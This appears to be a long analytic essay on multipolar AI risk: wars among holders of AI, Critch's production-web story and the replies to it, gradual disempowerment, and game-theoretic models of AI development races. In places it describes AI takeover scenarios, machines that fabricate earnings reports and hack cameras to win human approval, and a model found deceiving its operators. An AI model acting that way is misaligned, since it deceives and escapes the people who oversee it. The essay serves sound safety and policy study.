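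They found the evidence strongest on great-power war. In 2024 there were 61 armed conflicts involving at least one state, the most since records began in 1946. The war in Ukraine has become a testing ground for military AI. Ukraine's Avengers system identifies about 12,000 Russian targets a week from drone footage, and Russia, China, Iran and North Korea exchange lessons from the fighting. A clash between Chinese and Philippine ships could draw in the United States, which has a defence treaty with the Philippines.

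The Cold War is awkward for this hypothesis because none of its dozens of proxy wars led to a direct war between the superpowers. Kempkey and colleagues reply that the danger was high but leaders managed it, because they had hours to decide and well-tested ways to talk to each other. American warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984. Kempkey and colleagues may be right that AI would leave leaders less time to manage such danger. But if peace counts as evidence that leaders managed the danger well, and war would also have supported the hypothesis, it's hard to see what record could have counted against it.

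The paper's main point about terrorism is that people learn practical skills in war zones that they can't download. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 260 in the first half of 2023. Cartel members have reportedly gone to Ukraine for drone training since then, but the increase came first, so it mostly shows how quickly a criminal group can adopt a cheap weapon. Several attackers used AI for planning in 2025, but there is little sign that it made their attacks more effective. The paper describes its hypothesis about loss of control, which lies outside the coordination argument, as its most speculative.

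The paper acknowledges that it judges the direction of each effect but not its size, doesn't estimate the risk of great-power war, and may count some causes twice. Its whole argument also depends on capable AI reaching these smaller actors. It still concludes that the usual view, that smaller conflicts matter far less, is poorly supported on great-power war and on terrorism. That conclusion is weaker than it sounds. If smaller wars raised the yearly chance of a great-power war from 0.50% to 0.51%, the paper would be right about the direction, but hardly anyone would need to change their priorities.

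### Whether attack would beat defence

The offence-defence balance is how much easier or cheaper it is to attack than to defend with a given technology. If AI helped defenders as much as attackers, its spread to more holders would be much less frightening.

On land, AI may help defenders more than attackers. Kempkey and colleagues note that cheap drones and constant surveillance in Ukraine have meant ruinous losses for massed attacks with armoured vehicles, though they consider the overall balance unsettled. But aggressors can choose their weapons, as Tyre argued, and an excellent army makes a country no safer from a virus.

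AI is speeding up both attackers and defenders in computer security. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reported a rise in disclosed software flaws after the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, with signs that AI was finding flaws on a large scale. Developers can repair flaws they learn about. But Epoch AI also had an open model, GLM-5.3, study security repairs to the Firefox browser that the developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model used these repairs to work out how to attack six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 per release.

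Defenders can use open models too. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach by OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, called this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

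Both are partly right. Defenders with access to the strongest closed models get a head start of roughly half a year, which is plenty for a large software company but not for a hospital with old equipment. It is also much too short to protect a population against every virus someone might design.

Herd's first-mover advantage is the weakest of the three premises. To win outright, an attacker has to defeat everyone who could retaliate, which gets harder as the number of holders grows. If the attacker has a 90% chance of disabling each rival, independently of the others, it has a 73% chance of disabling all of three rivals but only a 12% chance of disabling all of twenty. With more holders, someone is more likely to try to take over the world but less likely to succeed, though a failed attempt could still be a catastrophe.

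A secret AI project would also be difficult to hide. Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at a single data centre has doubled every seven months, or about elevenfold in two years. A secret project would have to keep up with that growth while drawing enormous amounts of electricity, and rival governments would be using their own AI to look for it. Herd answers that self-replicating factories could grow out of sight. They might, but the attacker would first have to build them using ordinary suppliers and power lines.

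### Deterrence among nine and among ninety

The most reassuring precedent is that nine states have nuclear weapons and none has used one in war since 1945. Herd accepts the comparison but argues that nine is a small number. The number has stayed small partly because a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make, whereas copying a published AI model costs almost nothing.

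Eighty-one years without a nuclear attack do not show that the risk has been low. If the chance of an attack had been 1% every year, there would still have been a 44% chance of getting through those years without one. A yearly chance of 5% is much harder to believe, since it would have left less than a 2% chance of doing so. Suppose that nine holders together create a risk of 1% a year, and that ninety holders of the same kind create ten times as many independent chances for an attack. With ninety holders, the chance of getting through ten years without an attack would be 37%.

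Deterrence also works better on some holders than on others. It requires the victim to know who attacked, to be able to strike back, and to threaten something the attacker values. Governments have cities, armies and their own survival to lose, so a world of ten or twenty states with advanced AI might be tense but stable for a long time if each could retaliate after a surprise attack. According to Bostrom, American war plans leaned much more towards striking first until the mid-1960s, when both superpowers had acquired forces that could survive an attack. If a small group released a virus anonymously, its victims would not know whom to retaliate against, and some of the group's members might not care if they died.

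## Whether economic competition alone could ruin a world of obedient AI

Most routes to disaster described so far begin with an attack. In a March 2021 post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagined ordinary business driving humanity extinct, with no war and no single person or machine to blame. If obedient AI could produce that result, divided control would be dangerous even among companies and countries that never fought.

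### The production web

The story begins with software that can do most of a manager's job. Companies that use it make decisions faster and the rest fall behind, so nearly every industry adopts it. The most automated firms, in materials, construction, property and utilities, start trading mainly with each other, and manufacturers join them with robots that can build almost anything. Together they form what Critch calls a production web, a network of companies that can operate without outside suppliers. One of them develops software that improves the management software. Within a few years machines have replaced almost all the workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

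For a while people enjoy plentiful, cheap goods. But the firms find human-run banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so government auditors can no longer follow the money. Board members can't tell whether the firms are serving people or just keeping them content. The courts are little help, because competition law deals mainly with harm to consumers, who are better off than ever. By the time everyone agrees that the firms' goals are incompatible with human survival, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The firms keep using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines don't need, until people can no longer survive.

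Critch then changes the details, but every version ends in extinction. In one version, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, banks automate themselves and governments demand detailed reports, but some countries relax their rules to attract the firms. Their economies boom, and stricter countries have to follow or lose influence. In the fastest version, automated trading organisations appear within a month and are building 100,000 free houses a day by the end of the year.

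These versions share what Critch calls a "robust agent-agnostic process". A process is robust if it tends to recover when someone interferes with one of the participants, and agent-agnostic if the outcome barely depends on who carries out each part. Critch's example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. The people in front choose the route, but the group would reach the same restaurant whoever led. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat somewhere else than to persuade one person to leave the group.

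In the production web, competition sustains the process because a firm that stops to consult people loses business to one that doesn't. Repairing or persuading a single firm would achieve little, so Critch also wants to weaken the competition or change the rules for all firms at once. This is close to structural risk, but Critch puts more weight on the feedback that restores the process after a disturbance. Some of these processes could be useful. For example, Critch likes a proposal for a market in regulation, in which competition would help the rules keep up with technology.

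The different versions are weak evidence that the process is robust, because Critch wrote them all to end the same way. A group walking to a restaurant will turn round if it learns that the restaurant has closed, and shareholders who learned that their companies were about to use up the oxygen would have an even better reason to stop them.

### Why the owners would let it happen

Readers raised much the same objection in the comments on the post. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, thought the story described ordinary misalignment, since the management software wasn't serving the people who owned it.

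Paul Christiano argued in more detail that shareholders don't want production for its own sake, so a firm that served them would have no reason to pursue it. An obedient automated chief executive would explain to the board where things were heading. If oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure oxygen for people as it did to secure electricity for factories. Christiano agreed that competition would push firms to produce and invest efficiently, but argued that this doesn't determine what people do with the proceeds.

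Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees. At first the board meets regularly with its automated chief executive, which keeps the firm close to what the board wants. But the meetings also slow the firm down, so the board tells the system to carry on without them, perhaps after the system has warned that its decisions will suit the board less well. Every board wishes that all the others would keep their meetings, but the boards never reach an agreement, and competition law may hinder one. So the owners of each firm let it drift away from what they want.

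Christiano considered this a central example of misalignment, because a system isn't doing what you want if it keeps you happy from day to day while moving further from what you really want, or if it takes your property and won't return it when you ask. Another reader suggested that the dispute was about how much work the meetings would take. Competition would be the main cause of the trouble if a small team could correct the system in a couple of days, but the technology would be the main cause if correcting it took a large part of the effort that went into training it.

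If AI is controllable, Christiano is right that people would stop the firms before extinction. Even a board that had skipped its meetings for years could still call one, and its members would do so if they were running out of air. Critch is right that competition could lead owners to supervise their AI less than they would all like, and that a lot could go wrong before anyone called a halt. But the story ends in extinction only because nobody can stop the firms any more.

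Other writers have also grouped the production web with stories about losing control. *How plausible are AI takeover scenarios* includes it among seven prominent scenarios and defines a takeover as AI systems with undesirable goals making the most consequential decisions. A week after Critch's post, Christiano published a similar story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, in which the failure of control is explicit. Its machines look for whatever people will approve of in hindsight, so they fabricate earnings reports and hack cameras to show happy pictures. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter about alignment research, thought each story needed failures of both control and coordination to be plausible.

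### What it would cost to keep caring about people

Economic competition alone could ruin a world of obedient AI if looking after people were so expensive that any owner who did it went out of business. Christiano thought the cost was tiny. Suppose most investors reinvest 99% of their income and one reinvests 95%, spending the rest on living well. Christiano estimated that by the time the world economy had grown 10,000-fold, this investor's share would have fallen by about half. On the simplest assumption, that the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the reinvestment rate, the share falls by only 31%, and the investor ends up nearly 7,000 times richer.

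Critch answered that small advantages could add up without being large enough to alarm regulators. He imagined two countries whose cultures both want to preserve human values. In one, a subculture that cares more about efficiency grows up. It makes its country more productive and gains influence, until the other country feels threatened and lets a similar subculture grow. In this way, people who care little about human survival gradually gain power in both countries.

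This version fits the coordination argument better than the production web does, because every machine can obey its owner throughout. But it depends largely on fear of the rival state. A country whose share of world output has fallen by 31%, while its people have become thousands of times richer, has little reason to copy its rival unless it thinks the rival will use its wealth against it. Christiano similarly argued that taxes and war can shift wealth much faster than differences in saving, so the most obvious dangers of this kind of competition are a war between blocs and a scramble for resources in space that nobody securely owns.

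### Whether governments would step in

Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI and catastrophic risk, argued in the same discussion that governments would stop the production web. If their AI advisers were honest, leaders would know that they were going to die along with everybody else, and great powers already regulate companies and invade small countries for much less serious reasons. The United States, its NATO allies and Japan together then produced over $40 trillion a year, and China over $14 trillion. A handful of governments could therefore force everyone else to slow down, and they could give up a lot for safety and still stay ahead.

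Shulman acknowledged that this could change if AI let tiny firms and countries match the superpowers before the superpowers could prevent it. The spread of open models makes that exception more important than it looked in 2021, although a small country running a copied model would still have far fewer chips than the United States or China.

Critch asked whether Shulman was confident that American and Chinese cultures wouldn't race each other to give up control. Critch put the chance of two or more cultures doing this and causing human extinction this century at 10% or more. Shulman conceded that the American and Chinese governments could ruin the world by knowingly accepting enormous risks, even if each had aligned AI to advise it, but thought they probably wouldn't. Shulman found it very hard to imagine rival company boards causing such a disaster without an extreme failure of alignment.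 Christiano similarly thought that solving alignment would be enough to prevent the production web, though AI posed many existential risks besides misalignment.

Jesse Clifton, who studies conflict and cooperation between AI systems, replied that the two powers might wreck the world without knowingly taking such risks. Critch's post included a "flash war" started by a faulty alarm. In Clifton's version, leaders hand military decisions to systems that are less competent than the leaders believe. The systems recommend hair-trigger threats in good faith, something sets them off, and the war moves too fast for the leaders to stop.

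Shulman doubted that leaders would hand over control so completely and irreversibly, and argued that AI powerful enough to be given that control should also be able to forecast where its threats would lead. Clifton answered that leaders might see AI outperform people in many fields and wrongly assume that it would do so in this one. In the experiments on nuclear crises, language models often changed their advice when researchers repeated the question. That supports Clifton's worry about leaders trusting AI too early, but is weaker evidence about the far more capable systems Shulman had in mind. By this point the discussion had also moved from companies to armies, where it is much easier to see how obedient AI could lead to disaster.

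### What remains of the story

If owners can always correct and stop their AI, the early steps of the production web are still plausible but the last ones mostly aren't:

| Step in the story | Could it happen with controllable AI? |
|---|---|
| Firms automate because slower rivals lose business | Yes, since their owners want to survive |
| Machines replace almost all workers | Yes, if machines are cheaper |
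| Countries relax their rules to attract firms | Yes, and no AI has to disobey anyone |
| Auditors lose track of what firms are doing | Partly, since owners could order clear records but might prefer secrecy |
| Boards can't tell whether their firms serve them | No, unless they stop asking |
| Nobody can shut the firms down | Not for technical reasons, but people might depend on them too much to try |
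| Firms use up what people need to live | Only if each owner gains from damage that falls mostly on others |

The damage in the last row is a coordination failure. A commenter on Critch's post pointed out that a company can raise its share price by poisoning the place where its shareholders live. Each shareholder might prefer that no company did this, yet still profit from owning one that does.

Suppose the world has 200 equal countries, and each can allow a kind of factory that earns it 1 unit but does 3 units of damage, spread evenly over all of them. A country that allows the factory suffers only 0.015 units of the damage from its own factory, so it comes out ahead by 0.985. If all 200 allow it, each earns 1 unit and suffers 3. This could happen even if every AI were perfectly obedient and gave its government an accurate forecast of the result.

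If two equal blocs controlled all the factories, each would bear half the damage it caused. A factory that earned 1 would do 1.5 of damage to its own bloc, so the bloc would ban it without needing a treaty. This supports Shulman's view that a few large powers could control the danger. It also suggests that pollution would be worst where many governments each bore a small part of the harm, and that it would be much less likely to continue until everyone died. As the damage grew, each country would suffer more and have more reason to bargain.

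Obedient AI might also help with the bargaining. Kosoy thought that if people could align individual systems, they could ask those systems to work out how to cooperate. Clifton agrees that people can leave much of this work to highly capable assistants, but notes that the humans in charge would still have to decide which commitments to make. Clifton sees little reason to expect the first such systems and their overseers to think clearly about those decisions without preparation.

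### Losing influence while the machines obey

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a broader case than the production web. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI replaces people in these roles, institutions depend on people less, and votes and consumer choices have less influence over them. These losses can reinforce each other, for instance if companies with few human workers use their wealth to change the law. Eventually people might permanently lose their influence over the future without any AI seizing power.

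Suppose a government gets 90% of its revenue from taxes on wages. A general strike would soon bankrupt it, so it has to listen to its workers. Twenty years later, it gets 90% of its revenue from ten automated companies. A general strike would now cost it at most a tenth of its income, and the government could use machines to police the strike. Elections may still take place, but the government would have much less to fear from ignoring or cancelling them.

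Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, repeated Kosoy's and Christiano's objection in a comment on the paper. He doubted that this kind of failure was plausible if developers could align each system with their intentions at little extra cost. He worried more that a few people would use AI to seize power, a danger he thought needed quite different remedies.

The objection works well for people who own the machines, but less well for people who live on wages. Owners who dislike where the economy is going can give their AI different orders, and Christiano's arithmetic suggests that they could afford to. People with no capital have no share of the automated economy, and obedient AI will follow other people's orders. Even owners depend on the state to protect their property, and a ruler with an obedient army might take it.

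So most people could lose their influence while every AI remained under human control. But if a small group of owners or officials kept all the power and liked the result, this would be domination. It would be a coordination failure only if the people with power disliked the result too, for instance if every government wanted to keep its citizens employed but feared that its rivals would overtake it if it did. That could well happen between states in an arms race. It is less plausible that humanity as a whole would lose influence to obedient machines, because someone would still have to give them orders.

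### Collapse is a different danger

In a collapse, the power fails, shops run out of food and governments can't pay the police. People could lose their influence for good without any of this happening. In the middle of Critch's story, the shelves are full and houses are free. A collapse can also end, if enough people and knowledge survive to rebuild, while the loss of influence is frightening mainly because it might never end.

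In *A Polycrisis Threat Model for AI*, the philosopher Adam Bales describes how several interacting crises could cause a catastrophe, even if none would be catastrophic alone. This could happen even if AI stayed under human control. For example, criminals could use obedient AI to attack a power grid while companies used it to replace workers and a neighbouring state used it to develop a new weapon.

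The frequency of crises could matter as much as their size. If a country needs two years to recover from a serious crisis and one comes every five years, it has three good years to repair power lines and refill its reserves. If faster technological change brings a crisis every year, each one hits a country that is still recovering from the last. A bank failure that it could normally survive might then stop it from paying for food imports. Some of the damage would spread to its neighbours through trade and finance.

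Rivalry between states would make this worse. Countries can help each other through a disaster by sharing electricity, medicine and information about attacks. A government that suspects its neighbour of causing a blackout is more likely to close the border. All the countries might be better off if they kept trading, but each might hoard supplies because it expected the others to. Fragmentation could therefore help turn several manageable crises into a collapse, even if no state had decided to attack.

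This route is easier to reconcile with controllable AI than the production web is, but it gives little indication of how likely a worldwide collapse would be. Crises don't always make each other worse. A country that has had a blackout may buy generators, which will help in the next one, and governments could use AI to find shortages and reroute supplies. For the whole world to collapse, the damage would have to spread faster than the less affected countries could repair it.

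Some protections against collapse could further reduce human influence. A government might automate farms, ports and power stations to keep food supplied during an epidemic, but it would then need its citizens less. If nobody remembered how to run the farms by hand, people with full legal and technical power to switch the machines off might not dare to, because they would starve.

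## How the argument relates to the race between AI developers

The best-known argument about competition in AI is that it leads to machines nobody can control. Safety work takes time, because researchers have to test a system, find out why it misbehaves and fix it, perhaps many times. If two developers both think that the first to build a superintelligence will win nearly everything, each has a reason to skip some of that work for fear that the other will overtake it. This creates a race to the bottom, in which the developer that skips more safety work will tend to finish sooner, so the most powerful AI in the world may well be the one built with the least care.

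Something like this may have happened at OpenAI, which promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on controlling superhuman AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024, and they cite a report that the company had broken its promise. This doesn't prove that competition was the cause, since a company without rivals might also prefer to use its chips for products.

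The racing argument and the coordination argument both start with rivals who can't make each other keep a promise, but the AI then fails in the racing argument and works as intended in the coordination argument.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns the racing argument into a small mathematical model. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

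A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at an enmity of 1 it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, μ is 2 and enmity is 1. If neither team knows how capable either team is, each has a 50% chance of winning. A team that cut its safety level from 1 to 0.9 would raise its chance of winning to about 55%, but one in ten of those wins would be a disaster, so its chance of winning safely would fall to about 49%. Both teams therefore take full precautions, and the risk of disaster is zero.

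Now suppose both teams know both capabilities. The weaker team can see that it will lose if it plays safe, and since it thinks losing is no better than a disaster, it will take almost any risk to win. The stronger team can therefore win only if its safety level is no higher than its lead. If it is ahead by 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and wins with a 70% chance of disaster. If it is ahead by 1 or more, it can be completely safe. Over all possible leads, the chance of disaster averages 42%.

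The model's formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them make the race more dangerous. Surprisingly, so does more information about where each team stands, because a team that learns it is behind can no longer hope to win without cutting corners on safety.

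This differs from the theory of war, in which secrets make bargains harder to reach, because the teams in this model can't bargain. They can use information only to work out who needs to gamble. Keeping progress secret is therefore good advice only for rivals who have given up on a deal. Rivals who wanted to agree on a limit would need information to check that the other side was keeping to it, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can get in the way of trust.

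The model comes closest to the coordination argument in its treatment of enmity, which measures how bad a developer thinks losing the race would be compared with a global disaster. A company that loses the race loses money, and its owners probably wouldn't consider that as bad as a disaster. A government might, if it expected the winner to disarm it. The fear that could make a state attack its rival's data centres could therefore also make it take fewer safety precautions in its own. The model leaves out the attack, because the game ends when somebody builds the AI and the loser accepts the result. A state with nuclear weapons and an enmity of 1 might not accept losing.

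### Whether holding back can be rational

The usual defence of racing, as *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* sums it up, is that if we don't build it, they will, and that would be worse. This treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate with these payoffs:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
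| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2, although both would have got 3 if they had held back.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think this is the wrong game. They accept the assumptions that people use to justify racing, which are that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. They then argue that winning under those assumptions would be much less attractive than it sounds. An AI that could defeat a nuclear-armed superpower would give that superpower a reason to attack before anyone finished it. If it escaped control, it could defeat its owner's army too. If it didn't escape, the few people who ran it could use it to take over their own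 country. They therefore propose a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to race:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 0, B gets 2 |
| **A races** | A gets 2, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Here A should race only if it thinks B is very likely to race. If A puts the chance that B will hold back at t, holding back is worth 10t to A and racing is worth 2t + (1 − t), so holding back is better whenever t is above one in nine. This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could prevent a race even if they were far from perfect.

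But the numbers are illustrative, and the answer depends heavily on them. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, A would have to be more than 50% sure that B would not race. If it were worth more than 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again, and A would do better by racing even if it were certain that B would not.

Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a frightened state could still choose to race. In it, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it, and that holding back carries a 20% risk that China will build it instead. It considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction, so it goes ahead. This is a terrible bet for humanity, but a government that cares above all about its own survival would take it. Katzke and Futerman respond that the 20% isn't fixed, because an agreement between the two countries would make China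 less likely to build superintelligence.

The RAND model in Abraham, Kavner and Moon's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* contains both games. It begins with the prisoner's dilemma, but cooperation can become stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first, according to Tan's summary in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026). So the two camps mostly agree about the logic and disagree about how much a lone winner would gain.

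### Whether a worse disaster would deter anyone

Tan argues that once a race is under way, developers might risk a disaster no matter how bad it would be, because it would hit the loser as hard as the winner.

Suppose that deploying AGI costs 8 and has an 80% chance of working, and that a failure causes every country a loss of 100. The first country to deploy a working AGI wins a prize worth V. A country with no rivals would deploy only if 0.8V was greater than 28, which is the cost of 8 plus the expected loss of 20, so the prize would have to be worth more than 35. But a country that expects its rival to deploy an equally risky AGI faces the expected loss of 20 even if it waits. It can therefore ignore that loss and deploy if 0.8V is greater than 8, which is true for any prize above 10.

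If the prize is worth between 10 and 35, each country has a reason to deploy first even though it expects to lose by doing so. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". If the loss from a failure is 1,000 instead of 100, a country with no rivals would need a prize of 260 to justify deploying, but the threshold for a country in the race is still 10. A worse disaster therefore makes the race more harmful without slowing it. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so the horror of nuclear war does hold it back.

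The result holds only if waiting does nothing to prevent the disaster. If restraint has some chance of working, the size of the loss matters again. For example, if there were only a 50% chance that the rival would deploy, waiting would avoid half of the expected loss. The threshold would then be 22.5 for a loss of 100 and 135 for a loss of 1,000. Tan's model describes the end of a race that nobody else can stop, while RAND's model covers the choice of whether to start one.

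Tan adds that being conscientious can make people more dangerous. Suppose a country believes that its own AGI would be safe 80% of the time and its rival's only 70%. It thinks that deploying first would reduce everyone's expected loss by 10, which is more than the cost of deployment. It would therefore rush to deploy its AGI even if the AGI had no other value. The worse it thinks a disaster would be, the more it wants to deploy first, and both countries can believe that the other's AGI is less safe.

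One of Tan's remedies is to share the prize. With the original numbers, if the winner had to hand over about 42% of what it won, neither country would deploy until the prize reached 60, which is the right threshold for the two of them together. If it had to hand over half, neither would have a reason to go first. But this remedy depends on the winner keeping its promise to a rival that can no longer punish it. A's promise not to use its submarine-tracking AI failed for the same reason.

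### When self-interest favours a pause

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reach a more hopeful result because pausing can reduce the risk of disaster in their model. Each of two states can race, which carries a 15% risk of disaster if it wins, or pause, which carries none. A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth 0 when the winner takes everything, and a disaster is worth −C.

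Take two evenly matched states that have a fairly clear idea of what building superintelligence requires. If one of them races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 82%. The model's formulas then give three possibilities:

- If C is below about 1.6, both states race.
- If C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each will pause if it trusts the other to pause.
- If C is above about 8.9, each will pause even if the other races.

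If defeat were worth 0.3 instead of 0, those thresholds would fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. A government that thinks defeat is as bad as extinction, as the United States does in Katzke and Futerman's example, has a C of 0, so it always races against an equal rival.

States behave differently when one has a lead. Suppose one state would win 88% of the time if both behaved the same way, and C is 2. The leader then pauses regardless of what its rival does, because it will probably win anyway and doesn't want to ruin its victory. The other state races, because doing so while the leader pauses raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "subversion".

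The model is more useful for showing which factors matter than for predicting outcomes. The 15% is a rough figure based on surveys of experts. A "pause" in the model is a slowdown for safety, since somebody still wins the race afterwards. Neither state can attack the other in the model. Roussel and colleagues think governments are starting to take the danger more seriously, and cite the AI safety summits and institutes of 2023 and 2024 as evidence. American politics has been less encouraging since then. In September 2026, President Trump played down calls for a slowdown, according to an NPR report cited by Rendall and colleagues.

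### What would end one danger and leave the other

The easiest way to tell the two arguments apart is to see how each danger responds to the same change:

| Change | Danger that a hurriedly built AI escapes | Danger of a catastrophic clash between holders of obedient AI |
|---|---|---|
| Safety techniques that always work and cost no time | Gone | Remains, and could grow |
| A single careful developer with no rivals | Much smaller | Gone, but the developer could become a tyrant |
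| A secure lead for one side | Smaller, if the leader spends it on safety | Larger, if the other side can still attack |
| An enforceable agreement to slow down | Smaller | Smaller |

Safety techniques would end the racing argument if they worked perfectly and took no extra time or money, because a developer in a hurry would have no reason to skip them. If they delayed a project by six months, a rival might leave them out. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that aligned AI would by itself eliminate only one of the five catastrophic risks on their list, takeover by misaligned AI.

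Perfect AI safety could even make war more likely, because rivals would have one less reason to slow down together, more to gain from winning the race, and more to fear from losing it.

A careful monopolist would avoid both dangers, because it would have nobody to race or fight. But Katzke and Futerman note that the people in charge of a controlled superintelligence would have the same advantage over their own citizens as over foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier. They suggest that the AI should put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' orders, for the same reason that we might want soldiers to refuse illegal orders. This would help against a tyrant, and may be the best protection, but it would also make the AI less controllable in the sense used here.

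### How a lead can make AI safer and war more likely

When one side is well ahead, one of the two dangers can shrink while the other grows. In the race between two teams, a lead of 1 let the stronger team be completely safe. Tan similarly finds that a leader can be careful if reliable monitoring shows that its rival is far from being able to deploy anything. But as the leader gets close to finishing, the rival may rush out an unsafe system of its own as a last resort. A rival with missiles could also attack.

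Katzke and Futerman describe the same difficulty in terms of spying. If China can steal American models, the United States loses its lead and the time for safety work that the lead was supposed to provide. If China can't steal them, it has more reason to attack. They see only three ways the United States could build superintelligence without a serious risk of war. China might not understand what was at stake, but then there would have been no need to race. China might not know how close the United States was to succeeding, but a project of that size would be very hard to hide. Or China might think it could win the race, but then the race would be so close that nobody would have time to be careful.

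This last case counts against the hope that a balance of power would keep AI safe. Although two evenly matched states have less reason to attack each other, they have more reason to cut corners on safety.

The dangers can also make each other worse. A state rushing to develop AI has less time to negotiate and more to hide. If it gives a half-tested system access to military networks and the system does something nobody ordered, the other side may mistake this for an attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have a related worry about deterrence by sabotage. States that expected to threaten each other's AI projects for years would want systems that were good at working against a large part of humanity, and training a powerful AI to do this seems like a bad idea.

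### The case for winning the race

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He expected superintelligence to give a decisive military and economic advantage, and feared that a dictatorship that got it first could stay in power permanently. He therefore wanted the United States to get well ahead of China. Rendall and colleagues quote his answer to the worry about safety: "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". In his view, the United States could use part of its lead for safety work at the most dangerous moment, and then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength.

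Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, list several other arguments for it. If aligned AGI could cure diseases and make everyone richer, delaying it would postpone those benefits. Safety researchers may also need advanced models to study and to help with their research, so slowing AI down could slow safety research too.

They reply that much safety research consists of tests for dangerous behaviour, and a test is of little use to a developer under too much competitive pressure to stop when a model fails it. They also argue that if racing doubles the speed of progress, each generation of models is the latest for only half as long, so researchers have half the time to learn from it before a more dangerous one replaces it. Treaties, laws and public debate are even harder to speed up than research, and they don't move twice as fast just because AI does.

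They also doubt that winning the race would let a country dominate the world, since rivals can steal models or sabotage data centres to avoid falling far behind. An extremely rapid improvement in AI wouldn't necessarily help the leader either, because that is when it would be most likely to lose control of the AI that its dominance would depend on.

Rendall and colleagues question what would follow an American victory in the race. Aschenbrenner seems to assume that China would let the United States reach superintelligence without starting a preventive war, and that the United States could then either intimidate China into accepting its rules or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses. An American monopoly could also empower a dictator at home. Aschenbrenner's plan also requires an American government that wants to use its lead to improve safety. In their view, the Trump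 administration, which says it wants "global AI dominance", has shown little sign of this.

The main question seems to be whether the leader would give up its lead to make its AI safe. Suppose the United States is six months ahead when tests show that its best model is deceiving its operators, and fixing the problem will take four months. The president would have to let China close to within two months when both countries expected the winner to take everything. Every reason for getting the lead would then also be a reason to keep it. In the two-team model, the leader does use its whole lead for safety, but it knows exactly how far behind the other team is and how much risk it is taking, while a real president would be guessing about both.

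Aschenbrenner's argument would be much better if the lead were several years. The present lead of some months doesn't leave much to spend.

The critics' argument also has a weak point, which is that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say whether a country should race if it is certain that its rival will race regardless. Under both payoff tables above, it should. They reply that no government is ever certain of this, and that racing makes the rival more likely to race. This is a good reply as long as the rival hasn't already decided whether to race.

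### Whether China and the United States are racing

AI companies clearly compete with each other, and that is enough for the racing argument, since a company can build a dangerous AI without government help. It is much less clear that the two governments are racing to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that a country races to AGI when its decisions about advanced AI mainly serve the goal of getting there first, so wanting a strong AI industry doesn't by itself count as racing.

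Much of the evidence that the United States is racing consists of statements. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The Trump administration titled its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. In August 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the importance of speeding up American innovation and slowing geopolitical rivals. Rendall and colleagues report that Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

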